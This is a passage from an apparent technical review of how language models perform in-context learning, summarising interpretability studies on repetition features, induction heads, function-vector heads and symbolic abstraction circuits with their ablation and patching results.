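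The repetition latents in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) have this problem. The paper describes them in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Yao, Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" to find the layers that contribute most to repetition, then raised latents in those layers to 1.5–2 times their original activity. If the output became repetitive enough, they called the latent a repetition feature. They report that ordinary latents don't have this effect at the same strength, and that turning the repetition features down reduces repetition. But their definition depends only on what a latent does to the output, so a latent could meet it without ever responding to repetition in the prompt.

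Literal repetition is also much easier to continue than a rule. In "hot → lamp, hot → lamp, hot →", the model can copy the answer from the prompt. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the word "slow" hasn't appeared, so the model has to work out what the pairs have in common and apply it to "fast". Neurons that promote copying could make the model do worse on the second prompt by favouring "cold" or "small".

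Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, come closest to connecting the two. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten examples, labelled "Foo" if they fit a pattern and "Bar" if they didn't, and asked it to label a new item. Some tasks used strings of letters, such as "XHXH", which follows a pattern, and "ZEWF", which doesn't. Others used word pairs, where the pattern might be a fruit followed by an animal, as in "grape shark", and the "Bar" items were mismatched pairs from other categories.

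Doan and colleagues then switched off 250 repetition neurons, which they had identified from texts where the model repeated itself. When the neurons came from the last fifth of the layers, the share of pattern items that the model labelled correctly fell by 43 to 68 percentage points for letters, and by 38 and 59 points for the two word-pair tasks. In the word-pair tasks, a new fruit and a new animal fit the pattern without repeating any earlier word, so neurons found through literal repetition also matter for a more abstract regularity.

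Accuracy on the items without a pattern went up, which Doan and colleagues attribute to the model being less biased towards detecting repetition. But accuracy on these items would also go up if the model had just become less likely to write the label "Foo", whatever the input. Swapping the two labels in half of the prompts would distinguish these explanations.

The location of the effect also makes a general signal less likely. Hiraoka and Inui had suggested that neurons in the middle of the model detect repetition and those at the end reproduce it. But switching off the middle neurons lowered scores on the pattern items with ten examples by at most 7 points. Switching off the late neurons that did matter lowered Czech-to-English translation scores by 12.0 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation, when the prompt had no examples, and by 4.0 points when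 it had five. A signal that a pattern is under way should have more effect when the prompt contains a pattern.

### How to separate repetition from a rule

The prompts below have the same number of pairs and the same layout, but they should activate different kinds of latent at the last arrow.

| Prompt | Repeated words | Arrow layout | Any pattern | Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot → lamp, hot → lamp, hot → lamp, hot → | Active | Active | Active | Inactive |
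| hot → cold, big → small, early → late, fast → | Inactive | Active | Active | Active |
| go → went, eat → ate, see → saw, take → | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |
| hot → small, big → late, early → cold, fast → | Inactive | Active | Weaker | Inactive |

The shuffled pairs in the last row still form a loose pattern, because an adjective always follows an adjective, so a general signal should weaken there but may not disappear. Testing the latents on ordinary prose of the same length would rule out those that are always active. Researchers could also break the pattern partway through, for example by adding "rich → wealthy" to the opposites. A latent that responds only to the odd pair would be good evidence that the model tracks the pattern, even though the latent signals a break.

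To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers would have to steer with it on prompts that contain an example, because a bare word has no pattern to continue. Adding the signal should make "slow" more likely after "big → small, fast →" and "took" more likely after "eat → ate, take →". Removing it should make the model worse at both three-pair prompts but have little effect on "The opposite of fast is", where the instruction identifies the task.

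The experiments so far cover only parts of this design. The four-task search included literal copying and tasks with new words, but no shuffled examples. Doan and colleagues used repeated letters, new word pairs and mismatched pairs, but their model only had to label each item, not continue a pattern.

### Could a general signal choose the next word?

Some general machinery for following patterns probably exists, at least in Gemma 2 2B, since a few latents recur across quite different tasks and the sets of latents that contain them affect accuracy. It's much less certain that any single latent represents "a pattern is under way", because the shared latents might be active on most text and the repetition neurons might mainly help to produce output.

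A general signal could be enough for literal repetition if it led attention heads to copy the word that followed last time. But it can't supply a rule for new words, since it would be the same after "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where the answer is "slow", and after "hot → warm, big → large, fast →", where the answer is "quick". The rule would have to come from a task-specific feature, a combination of several features, or directly from the examples through attention.

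## Can matching and copying explain the continuation without a pattern feature?

A model could continue a pattern without representing it anywhere if the rule comes directly from the examples through attention. It would find an earlier example that resembles the new case and copy that example's answer. This account has an advantage over one that relies on a pattern feature, because researchers have traced the basic operation in detail in small transformers and because the operation can handle pairings that never occurred in training.

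### The induction circuit

Given "red lamp blue chair red", an *induction head* finds the earlier "red" and predicts the word that followed it, "lamp". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers:

1. At "lamp", a *previous-token head* reads the token before it and adds the information "comes after red" to the residual stream. At "chair", it adds "comes after blue".
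2. At the final "red", the induction head looks for a position marked "comes after red". It finds "lamp" and makes that word more likely as the next token.

A single layer can't do this matching and copying. An attention head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier positions, and the vector at "lamp" contains no information about "red" until a head in an earlier layer has put it there.

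The circuit doesn't rely on a stored list of word pairs, so it works on unrelated tokens. Olsson and colleagues include this in their definition of an induction head. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's probability.

### From identical tokens to similar ones

Literal repetition covers few interesting prompts, because the new case is usually new. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed a looser form, which they write as

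$$[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \to [B]$$

where $A^*$ resembles $A$ and $B^*$ resembles $B$ without being the same token. The mechanism would stay the same, but the heads would compare meanings or categories instead of exact words. They suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

In one of their examples, a model with 13 billion weights is given lines such as "April frog: 0" and "June grape: 1", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon of a new line, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, compared with the roughly 25% expected from a head that ignored the categories. The same head also copied random tokens, so it met the strict definition of an induction head.

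Olsson and colleagues found broader evidence by studying models during training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period.

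They then altered the architecture so that a head could compare the current token with the token before each earlier position, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, even one-layer models showed the improvement, and two-layer models showed it sooner. Removing induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure.

The case is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each one's training, so the evidence is mostly a coincidence in timing. They also point out that models may learn at this stage to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. And their measure is an average over ordinary text, which contains many repeated names and phrases, so a model could score better by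 learning to repeat "Dursley" in a Harry Potter novel without getting any better at antonyms.

### Labelling a review without a rule for labelling

Matching is at its most convincing when the answer is a label that already appears in the prompt. Take this invented example:

"A dull film → negative, A warm, funny film → positive, An awful meal → negative, A wonderful meal → positive, A delightful film →"

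*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) divides the computation into three steps. The model first *encodes* each review, including whether it is favourable, at the arrow that follows the review. Attention heads then *merge* this summary with the label, so the first "negative" also contains information about a dull film. At the last arrow, other heads *retrieve* the labels whose summaries resemble the new review and *copy* them.

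If $q$ is what a head looks for at the last arrow, $k_i$ is the summary stored at label $i$ and $v_i$ is the label's identity, the last step is ordinary attention. Leaving out a scaling constant and the attention paid to other tokens, the head's output is

$$\sum_i \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}\, v_i$$

Suppose one head compares sentiment, with a score of 2 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Each "positive" then gets $e^2/(2e^2 + 2)$, or 44% of the attention, and each "negative" gets 6%, so the head copies "positive" with a total weight of 88%. A second head might compare topics and match films with films. It would attend equally to one negative and one positive film review, so it would favour neither label. Together the heads favour "positive", although nothing in the model represents the instruction "label the sentiment".

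Cho and colleagues looked for these steps in Llama 3 and Falcon models on six sentence-classification datasets. More than half of the heads that attended strongly to the labels showed no preference for the correct ones, as expected if many heads compare properties irrelevant to the task. To test whether the steps matter, the researchers cut the corresponding attention connections in Llama 3 8B, which scored 68.6% with four examples.

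| Connection cut in every layer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Example text to the token before its label | −30.6 |
| New text to the token before the answer | −28.4 |
| Token before each label to that label | −3.4 |
| Labels to the token before the answer | −10.2 |
| (No examples in the prompt) | −17.9 |

Cutting the same number of other connections lowered the score by at most 1.6 points. The fourth row is the most informative because it removes the retrieval step. Examples raised the model's score by 17.9 points, and blocking retrieval removed 10.2 of those, a bit more than half. The remaining 7.7 points must come through other routes. The first row is harder to interpret because the model scored well below its score with no examples. Damaged examples seem to mislead the model, so this loss overstates how much the examples normally help.

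### A closer test with made-up labels

When the labels are words like "positive", the model may be using what it learned about sentiment labels in training. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, mostly avoid this by using labels such as "foo" and "bar". They tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on sorting sentences into two classes, with up to twelve examples.

They compared prompts that differ in one place and patched activations from one into the other. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout, the preferred answer flipped. In Qwen3-4B, 86% of this effect passed through the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29, which determine what a head copies. When they replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, about 80% of the effect passed through the keys at the same tokens and layers, which determine where a head attends. Using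 another sentence of the same class had almost no effect. So each label token holds a label to copy and a class to match, much as the three-step account requires.

About twenty heads write the class into the label tokens, directly from the words of the example. That may explain why Cho and colleagues lost so little accuracy when they cut the link between a label and the token before it. About ninety heads in later layers then match the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels. Gao and Gao describe these later heads as induction heads that match on a class, and estimate that 60% of the effect of switching a class passes through them.

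The circuit also contains something close to the general pattern signal from the previous section. Early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice, and later heads combine this into a single direction at the last arrow. This signal makes the matching heads attend to the examples. Without it, they attend mostly to the start of the prompt and favour neither label. The signal has a causal effect on whether the model uses the examples, but it carries no information about which rule they follow. It presumably stays off for "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where no answer repeats.

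This is strong evidence that a model can follow a new labelling scheme without a feature for that scheme, as long as it has a feature for the distinction the scheme uses. Pan and colleagues' large models may have learned arbitrary labels this way.

### When the answer is nowhere in the prompt

On the antonym prompt, even perfect matching and copying can produce only "cold" or "small", not "slow". In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem for countries and capitals, and conclude that induction heads alone can't explain few-shot learning in practice.

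The looser form doesn't obviously help. It allows the model to answer with something *like* "cold", but "slow" is like "cold" mainly in being the opposite of its partner, and the account was supposed to work without that rule. The model also couldn't just add the difference between "hot" and "cold" to "fast", because that difference is largely about temperature. It would have to extract what that difference has in common with the difference between "big" and "small", and a representation of what they have in common would be a representation of the rule.

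Copying can still help by fetching the word to transform. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish ordinary induction heads from *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They gave models a list of ten words and a second list to complete with their translations, synonyms or antonyms, and replaced the outputs of each kind of head with averages. In Llama 2 7B, removing the concept heads made the model worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. Removing the ordinary heads left the model unable to copy nonsense text but had little effect on the other tasks.

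The concept heads carry much the same information whichever language a word is in, so they seem to supply only the meaning of "fast". Something else has to determine whether the model writes "quick", "rapide" or "slow". A function vector or a task-execution feature could do that, perhaps by acting on the heads that map words to their opposites.

### Comparing the two kinds of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose average outputs make up a function vector. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They ranked the heads in each model twice, once by how well each head matched repeated random tokens and once by how much its average output helped on prompts with shuffled answers.

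The top 2% of heads on the two rankings did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. But the scores are related, since in most models the typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile as an induction head, and vice versa. Removing "induction heads" can therefore also remove heads that contribute to function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads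 still lowered accuracy substantially. The difference between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model both kinds mattered about equally.

Olsson and colleagues measured the difference between early and late tokens. On that measure, the order reversed in models with over 345 million weights, and induction heads mattered more. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from their different definitions of in-context learning. For few-shot prompts, task accuracy is the more relevant measure.

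The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot prompts but chose induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. They reduced this bias by using different tasks to choose the heads and to test them. A bigger limitation is that their induction score measures only literal matching. A head that compares the sentiment of two reviews might score poorly on it, and might also score poorly as a function-vector head, because averaging its output over many prompts would mix both labels. The results are good evidence that few-shot learning in larger models doesn't depend mainly on literal induction heads, but they don't rule out matching by meaning.

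### Heads that change role

Induction may nevertheless help function-vector heads form. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many strong function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, then lost that behaviour as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the other direction.

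They suggest that induction may be an early version of the more capable mechanism. Alternatively, the later heads may do both, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is divided between the two. They consider this less likely because function-vector heads without a high induction score also matter a great deal.

Observing training can't show whether the first kind of head is needed for the second. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) intervened in training instead. It compared two models with a billion weights each, one trained normally and one trained using HAPAX, a method that ignores the model's errors on any token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier matching pair. Such tokens made up 31.7% of the training tokens. The HAPAX model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating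 random tokens was 66% lower.

They tested both models on 34 tasks that call for an answer beyond the examples. In some of these tasks, the right answer can still appear in the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that prevented this.

| Tasks and prompts | Normal training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, right answer excluded from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
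| Three sentence-level tasks, ordinary examples | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, right answer excluded | 4.7% | 18.1% |

Suppressing copying barely affected average performance, and it helped when the right answer was absent from the prompt. Function-vector heads still formed and still mattered. It seems that a model can learn to answer with new words without induction heads first forming abruptly. On the sentence-level tasks, however, the normally trained model did well only when the right answer appeared in the examples, which suggests that it was copying labels.

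Both models did poorly on these tasks (neither exceeded about 6% on translation), and the main results come from one training run of each kind. The HAPAX model also kept some induction ability, so the experiment doesn't show that function-vector heads could develop without any.

### How a small model learns to choose a task

Minegishi and colleagues built an artificial problem that copying can't solve. It has 64 kinds of item and three "tasks", each a different table that assigns labels to the items. The model receives four items with their labels from one table, then a new item that it has to label from the same table. It must therefore learn all three tables during training and use the examples to choose between them, much like choosing between "opposite" and "synonym" for a familiar word.

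They trained a two-layer attention network with a small MLP on top. With one head per layer, its accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention patterns changed each time:

- **At 30–40%,** the network ignored the examples and used only the new item. With three tables to choose from, it could do little better than guess.
- **At about 75%,** it also attended to the labels in the examples, but not to which item each label belonged to.
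- **At 100%,** the first layer joined each item to its label, and the second layer read these joined pairs.

The middle stage works by elimination, which is easiest to see in a simplified version with two tables, $K$ items and a different label for each item within a table. The new item then has two possible labels. The right one can't appear in the examples, since it belongs to the new item alone. If one of the two does appear, it must be wrong. With four examples, the probability of this is

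$$p = 1 - \binom{K-2}{4} \bigg/ \binom{K-1}{4} = \frac{4}{K-1}$$

and the expected accuracy is $p + (1-p)/2$, or 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. The accuracy of trained networks closely matched the formula. Here the model benefits from the examples by *avoiding* a label in the prompt, which is the reverse of copying.

Shuffling the labels among the examples doesn't affect a circuit that ignores the pairing, and accuracy on shuffled prompts rose when this circuit formed. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar circuits explain why large models often tolerate random labels. Cho and colleagues instead propose that a label's own meaning reinforces the parts of the review that agree with it and weakens the rest.

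The final circuit starts like an induction circuit, by joining each label to what came before it. The second layer then uses the pairs to work out an answer that none of them contains. So finding that a model joins examples to their labels isn't evidence for copying in particular. Minegishi and colleagues found the same order in GPT-2 XL on film reviews, where labels attend to their reviews in early layers and the last token attends to the labels later, but this would fit either account.

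### Which prompts each account explains

The crucial difference between prompts is whether the answer, or a label that stands for it, is already there to copy.

| Prompt | What matching can supply | What else the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| "red lamp blue chair red" | The whole answer | Nothing |
| Reviews labelled "foo" and "bar" | The label | A way to tell good reviews from bad |
| Reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" | The label | The same, though knowledge of the label words also helps |
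| "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" | The meaning of "fast" | The relation "opposite", and the word "slow" |
| "hot → cold 3, big → small 3, quiet → loud 5, fast →" | The layout, and the meaning of "fast" | Opposites, letter counting and a way to combine them |

Both mechanisms can operate on the same prompt. With "positive" and "negative" as labels, Gao and Gao found that part of the model's preference followed the examples through the matching heads, and part followed the meaning of the words and bypassed the circuit. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B could still copy ordinary English words with either kind of induction head alone. When they removed 32 ordinary induction heads and asked it to repeat a passage, it paraphrased instead. Minegishi and colleagues saw something similar when their small network had two heads per layer, with one head ignoring the examples and the other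 using them in full.

A prompt on which copying and the antonym rule predict different words would show more clearly how much a model relies on each. In "fast → lamp, hot → cold, big → small, fast →", literal copying gives "lamp" and the antonym rule gives "slow". Removing the induction heads should make "slow" more likely, and removing an antonym feature should make "lamp" more likely. If removing the feature had no such effect, the feature probably doesn't produce "slow" on the ordinary antonym prompt either, unless other components compensated for its removal.

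## How does the model combine several examples into one pattern?

On the antonym prompt, matching can supply the meaning of "fast" but not the rule, so at the last arrow the model also needs the relation that "hot → cold" and "big → small" share. It could infer a candidate rule from each pair separately and add the results at the last arrow, or it could use earlier pairs to interpret later ones before combining them. The difference matters most when some examples fit more than one rule.

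### Adding up separate examples

*Counting Hypothesis* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) argues that the model simply adds up information from the examples. It illustrates this with the prompt "Paris: France, London: UK, Washington DC:". In training, the model has learned to associate Paris with both France and fashion. The paper supposes that the model stores these possible answers in different *subspaces*, or groups of directions, with France in a geographic subspace and fashion in one for art. London also brings up "UK" from the geographic subspace. If the model draws about equally on every example at the last colon, it receives geographic information twice and leans towards "US".

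Equal attention to the examples would explain why more of them help. It averages the examples, which keeps what they share and partly cancels what is specific to each, as happens when states are averaged over many prompts. If the specific parts of $N$ examples are unrelated vectors of about equal length, the length of their average shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. With ten examples, that length is about a third of its value with one, while the shared part stays the same.

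The direct evidence for the hypothesis is weak. For six models and six tasks, Lee and Vijayan broke down the activations at separators and at answers into components, and usually found at least one pair of similar components. But they looked at the closest pair, and for further analysis they chose the number of components that made the closest pairs most alike. They also didn't change any activations to test whether the shared components affect the answer. The components could reflect the prompt's layout or anything else all its tokens have in common.

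### Tracing information between positions

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova and colleagues tested whether it is enough for Gemma 2 2B to process the examples separately. They used five tasks: copying a word, capitalising a word, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. With ten examples, the model gets between 88% and 100% of the answers right.

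They treated each prompt as a set of positions joined by links, where a link means that attention heads at one position read from another. To cut the link from "cold" to the last arrow, for instance, they replaced the keys and values that the arrow reads at "cold" with those from a prompt of random words in the same layout. They did this in every layer and head at once, without changing what other positions read from "cold". This removed information about the words but not about the layout.

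For the separate-examples test, they kept only the links from each input to its own answer, and from the answers and the new word to the last separator. On the antonym prompt, "small" could then read "big" but not "hot" or "cold". In a further test, they restored the links from each input to the next input and from each answer to the next answer. These are the accuracies with ten examples:

| Task | Whole model | Separate examples | Neighbouring examples linked |
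|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising | 99% | 55% | 94% |

Adding up separate examples nearly explains the first three tasks, but loses around half of the accuracy on the other two, capitals and capitalising. Each task had only 100 test cases, so a difference of one or two points means little, but these losses are far too large to be chance. In Gemma 2 27B, separate examples were nearly enough for capitals (80%, compared with 89% for the whole model) but gave only 34% on capitalising. Restoring the links among all the answers raised accuracy on capitalising to 90%.

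Information passes between examples mostly in the lower half of the model, and the last separator collects the results in the middle and upper layers. The heads that produce function vectors mostly belong to this later stage, so the information they collect at "small" may already depend on "hot → cold".

Bakalova and colleagues also tested what the links carry by swapping in information from other prompts. When the last separator received information from different countries with their correct capitals, the model did as well as before, so these links carry the relation and not the particular words. When the countries were paired with the wrong capitals, performance collapsed, as it did with mismatched pairs in three of the other tasks. For athletes, however, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy with mismatched pairs. It seems that those examples only need to convey "an athlete, then a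 sport", and the model's own knowledge supplies the right sport.

The links between examples mostly carry information about the kind of word involved. When the researchers removed information about the kind of answer from the links between answers, the model made more copying errors. This may explain why capitalising depends so heavily on these links, since "mousse → Mousse" is a copy except for one letter. Information that the earlier answers also start with a capital may help the model distinguish capitalising from copying.

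Another test supports part of the counting hypothesis. Keys at the answers and queries at the last separator together determine how much the separator attends to each answer. The researchers replaced either the keys or the queries with those from other valid prompts for the same task, and accuracy barely changed on any of the five tasks. These heads therefore don't have to favour examples that resemble the new word, unlike the matching heads for labelled reviews. Roughly equal attention seems a fair approximation here, but the information at each answer depends on the other examples.

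### When most examples are ambiguous

Some English verbs, such as "put" and "spread", have the same form in the present and the past, so the pair "put → put" fits both the past-tense rule and a copying rule. Bakalova and colleagues made prompts with seven pairs like this and three that fit only the past-tense rule, like "go → went", followed by a new verb such as "notice".

A Bayesian learner would barely update on the ambiguous pairs, because copying and forming the past tense both make "put → put" almost certain. A single "go → went", however, would nearly rule out copying. Adding up each pair's separate contribution works worse on this prompt. If each ambiguous pair looks mainly like copying when processed alone, the sum includes seven misleading contributions and only three good ones.

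The whole model still got 95% right. When the examples were processed separately, accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 93% when there were no ambiguous pairs, and most of the errors were copies. Linking neighbouring examples raised accuracy to 68%. Only a wider set of links, including some through the separators, raised it to about 90%.

This exchange could help in two obvious ways. The clear pairs could change how the model represents "put → put", so that this pair also indicates the past tense. Or the ambiguous pairs could change how the model represents "go → went", so that this pair has more influence on the answer. To find out which, the researchers started from the circuit that scored about 90% and replaced the information that the last separator received from one group of pairs.

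| Pairs replaced | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Ambiguous | Prompts with only ambiguous pairs | 90% |
| Ambiguous | Prompts with only clear pairs | 94% |
| Clear | Prompts with only ambiguous pairs | 2% |
| Clear | Prompts with only clear pairs | 46% |

The last row is the most informative because accuracy fell by nearly half even though the replacements were good past-tense examples. The model had processed these replacements without any ambiguous pairs nearby. So clear pairs must carry extra information when ambiguous pairs surround them, which helps them override the misleading ones. What the model does to the ambiguous pairs doesn't seem to matter.

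When two of the three example pairs were ambiguous, the whole model scored only 66%, although by Bayesian reasoning the one clear pair should be enough to identify the pattern.

Task-detection features activate on completed examples, but a feature that activated equally on "went" whatever the other examples were couldn't by itself produce the drop to 46%. Either the feature's strength depends on the other examples, or the model also represents something else. Kharlapenko and colleagues couldn't have seen this, because their circuits pooled all the answers in a prompt.

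### Turning words into roles

Tracing links shows where information goes but not what the heads compute. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also propose what the heads compute for one simple kind of pattern. They gave Llama 3 70B three-word groups, made of random words, that followed one of two rules. In an ABA group the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB group it repeats the second. After seeing two complete groups, the model finished another correctly 95% of the time.

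Take the invented prompt "lamp tree lamp, dog sky dog, cup rain", which should continue with "cup". Yang and colleagues describe three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* turn words into roles. At the second "lamp", such a head attends to the first "lamp" and outputs that word's place in the group instead of the word itself. The position now carries the role A.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* predict the next role. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last word of each complete group, where they find role A both times.
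3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has role A in the unfinished group, and copy "cup".

The test for the first two stages is an ingenious use of activation patching. Compare these two prompts:

- **ABA:** "lamp tree lamp, dog sky dog, cup rain"
- **ABB:** "tree lamp lamp, sky dog dog, rain cup"

The complete groups end in the same words in both prompts, and the right answer to both is "cup". Patching copies a head's output from the ABB run into the ABA run. If the head carries only the word "cup", this would change nothing. A head that carries role B should make the model choose "rain", the second word of the ABA prompt's unfinished group, which isn't the right answer to either prompt. The head's score measures how far the patch shifts the model's preference from "cup" towards "rain", before the model computes probabilities.

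As the account predicts, the patches had this effect in early layers at the last word of each complete group and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped "cup" and "rain" in the unfinished group. The heads that carried the word itself were in later layers.

For each stage, they then removed heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers did comparable damage only when almost none were left. The scores and the removal tests each used only 20 prompts, but Wessel later found the same three stages in other models with larger samples.

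The roles aren't completely abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were most alike when the roles matched, but they also contained some information about the particular words, so a single direction for "role A" would describe these outputs only approximately.

Yang and colleagues also found that, across the model, a head's symbolic induction score correlated strongly with its function-vector score (0.82) but only weakly with its ordinary induction score (0.13). So for ABA and ABB, a function vector may consist largely of the predicted role. Such a vector comes close to a known-rule feature, because it represents the rule and determines which word the model copies. But in these patterns, the answer is already in the unfinished group. To get from "fast" to "slow", the model needs a last stage that also transforms the word it fetches.

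### From one example to ten

Llama 3 70B needs only two examples to do this task well, so it is hard to observe how the circuit develops as examples are added. Smaller models improve more slowly. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the ABA rule rises from 17% with one example to 93% with four and 99% with ten.

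In Gemma, mostly the same heads mattered as examples accumulated, which suggests that the model did not switch methods. The four strongest symbolic induction heads with one example were still among the top five with ten, and no stage of the computation appeared suddenly. The effects did grow. On the ABB rule, the score of the leading symbolic induction head rose from 0.9 to 7.4.

The table gives the scores of some leading heads, averaged over both rules.

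| Head | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, symbolic induction | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Llama, symbolic induction | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Qwen, symbolic induction | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Gemma, retrieval | 0.82 | 2.48 | 3.94 | 6.73 |
| Llama, retrieval | 2.58 | 3.75 | 5.42 | 7.47 |
| Qwen, retrieval | 1.19 | 2.18 | 3.26 | 3.69 |

Qwen is an exception to the steady growth. Its leading symbolic induction head had a smaller effect with ten examples than with one, apparently because more heads shared the computation. The scores measure a head's effect on the final answer, not the strength of its output. An earlier head's score could therefore rise without any change in its output if the retrieval heads respond more readily when there are more examples.

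Patching gives better evidence that the circuit works before the model is accurate. Wessel ran a prompt with ten examples, saved the outputs of the heads in the circuit and copied them into a prompt with one example or none. In Gemma, patching all available stages raised accuracy on the ABA rule from 17% to 88% with one example and from 1% to 56% with none. Given the same pair of words with no examples, outputs from an ABA run led the model to predict the first word, and outputs from an ABB run led it to predict the second. Patching random heads instead had almost no effect.

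These figures somewhat overstate how much of the *rule* the patches transfer. Both runs ended in the same two words, so the retrieval heads in the ten-example run had already found the right answer and could pass it on directly. Wessel argues that if this were all, patching should give the full 99%, but a handful of heads might just transfer the answer imperfectly. A cleaner test takes the symbolic induction heads' outputs from a run with entirely different words, which can carry the rule but not the answer. These are the accuracies on the ABA rule:

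| Model and prompt | No patch | Symbolic induction heads, different words | Retrieval heads, same words | All stages, same words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no examples | 1% | 23% | 18% | 56% |
| Gemma, one example | 17% | 54% | 67% | 88% |
| Llama, no examples | 3% | 39% | 48% | 72% |
| Llama, one example | 60% | 83% | 85% | 95% |
| Qwen, no examples | 0% | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Qwen, one example | 27% | 56% | 86% | 96% |

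The rule on its own clearly transfers in Gemma and Llama, even to a prompt with no examples. In Llama, the patch worked as well with different words as with the same ones. In Qwen, when the prompt had no examples, the different-word patch barely helped on ABA, though it raised accuracy on ABB from 3% to 27%.

### Function vectors in the same circuit

Wessel also tested the link to function vectors directly. For each rule, Wessel summed the average outputs of 29 important heads in Gemma to get a vector, then injected it at layer 12 while the model processed prompts with no examples. Wessel then removed one stage of the circuit to see whether the vector still worked.

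| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

The vector can replace the symbolic induction heads completely for ABB and largely for other patterns, but it depends on the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word. This fits the earlier evidence that function vectors act through later layers.

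However, Wessel multiplied the vector by 25. At its original strength, it raised accuracy on ABA only from 1% to 2%, and multiplying it by ten gave 55%. A prompt with ten examples must therefore contain something else that makes the rule effective. This could plausibly be the repeated layout, since Todd and colleagues' function vectors also worked much better after shuffled examples than after none. The patches from the ten-example run did not need to be amplified, so they are better evidence of what happens in normal use.

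### Do the examples create the representation or strengthen it?

The model's attention heads exist before the first example, but the examples have to supply the information about which rule applies. The prompt "cup rain" alone doesn't indicate whether to repeat the first word or the second, and Gemma seldom does either. Wessel's results suggest that for these two rules, at least in Gemma and Llama, the examples supply this information to heads that can already use it, and further examples mainly strengthen the signal.

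Evidence from other tasks mostly agrees. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes task-related heads that increase in number and produce larger outputs as examples are added. In 14 of 17 tasks, their number or strength correlated with accuracy. Replacing their outputs on failed prompts with averages from successful ones corrected some of the failures, so the heads' outputs affect accuracy. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* (2025) also attributes part of the benefit of more examples to a circuit whose causal importance grows, though it reports that the model separates the concepts more clearly as well.

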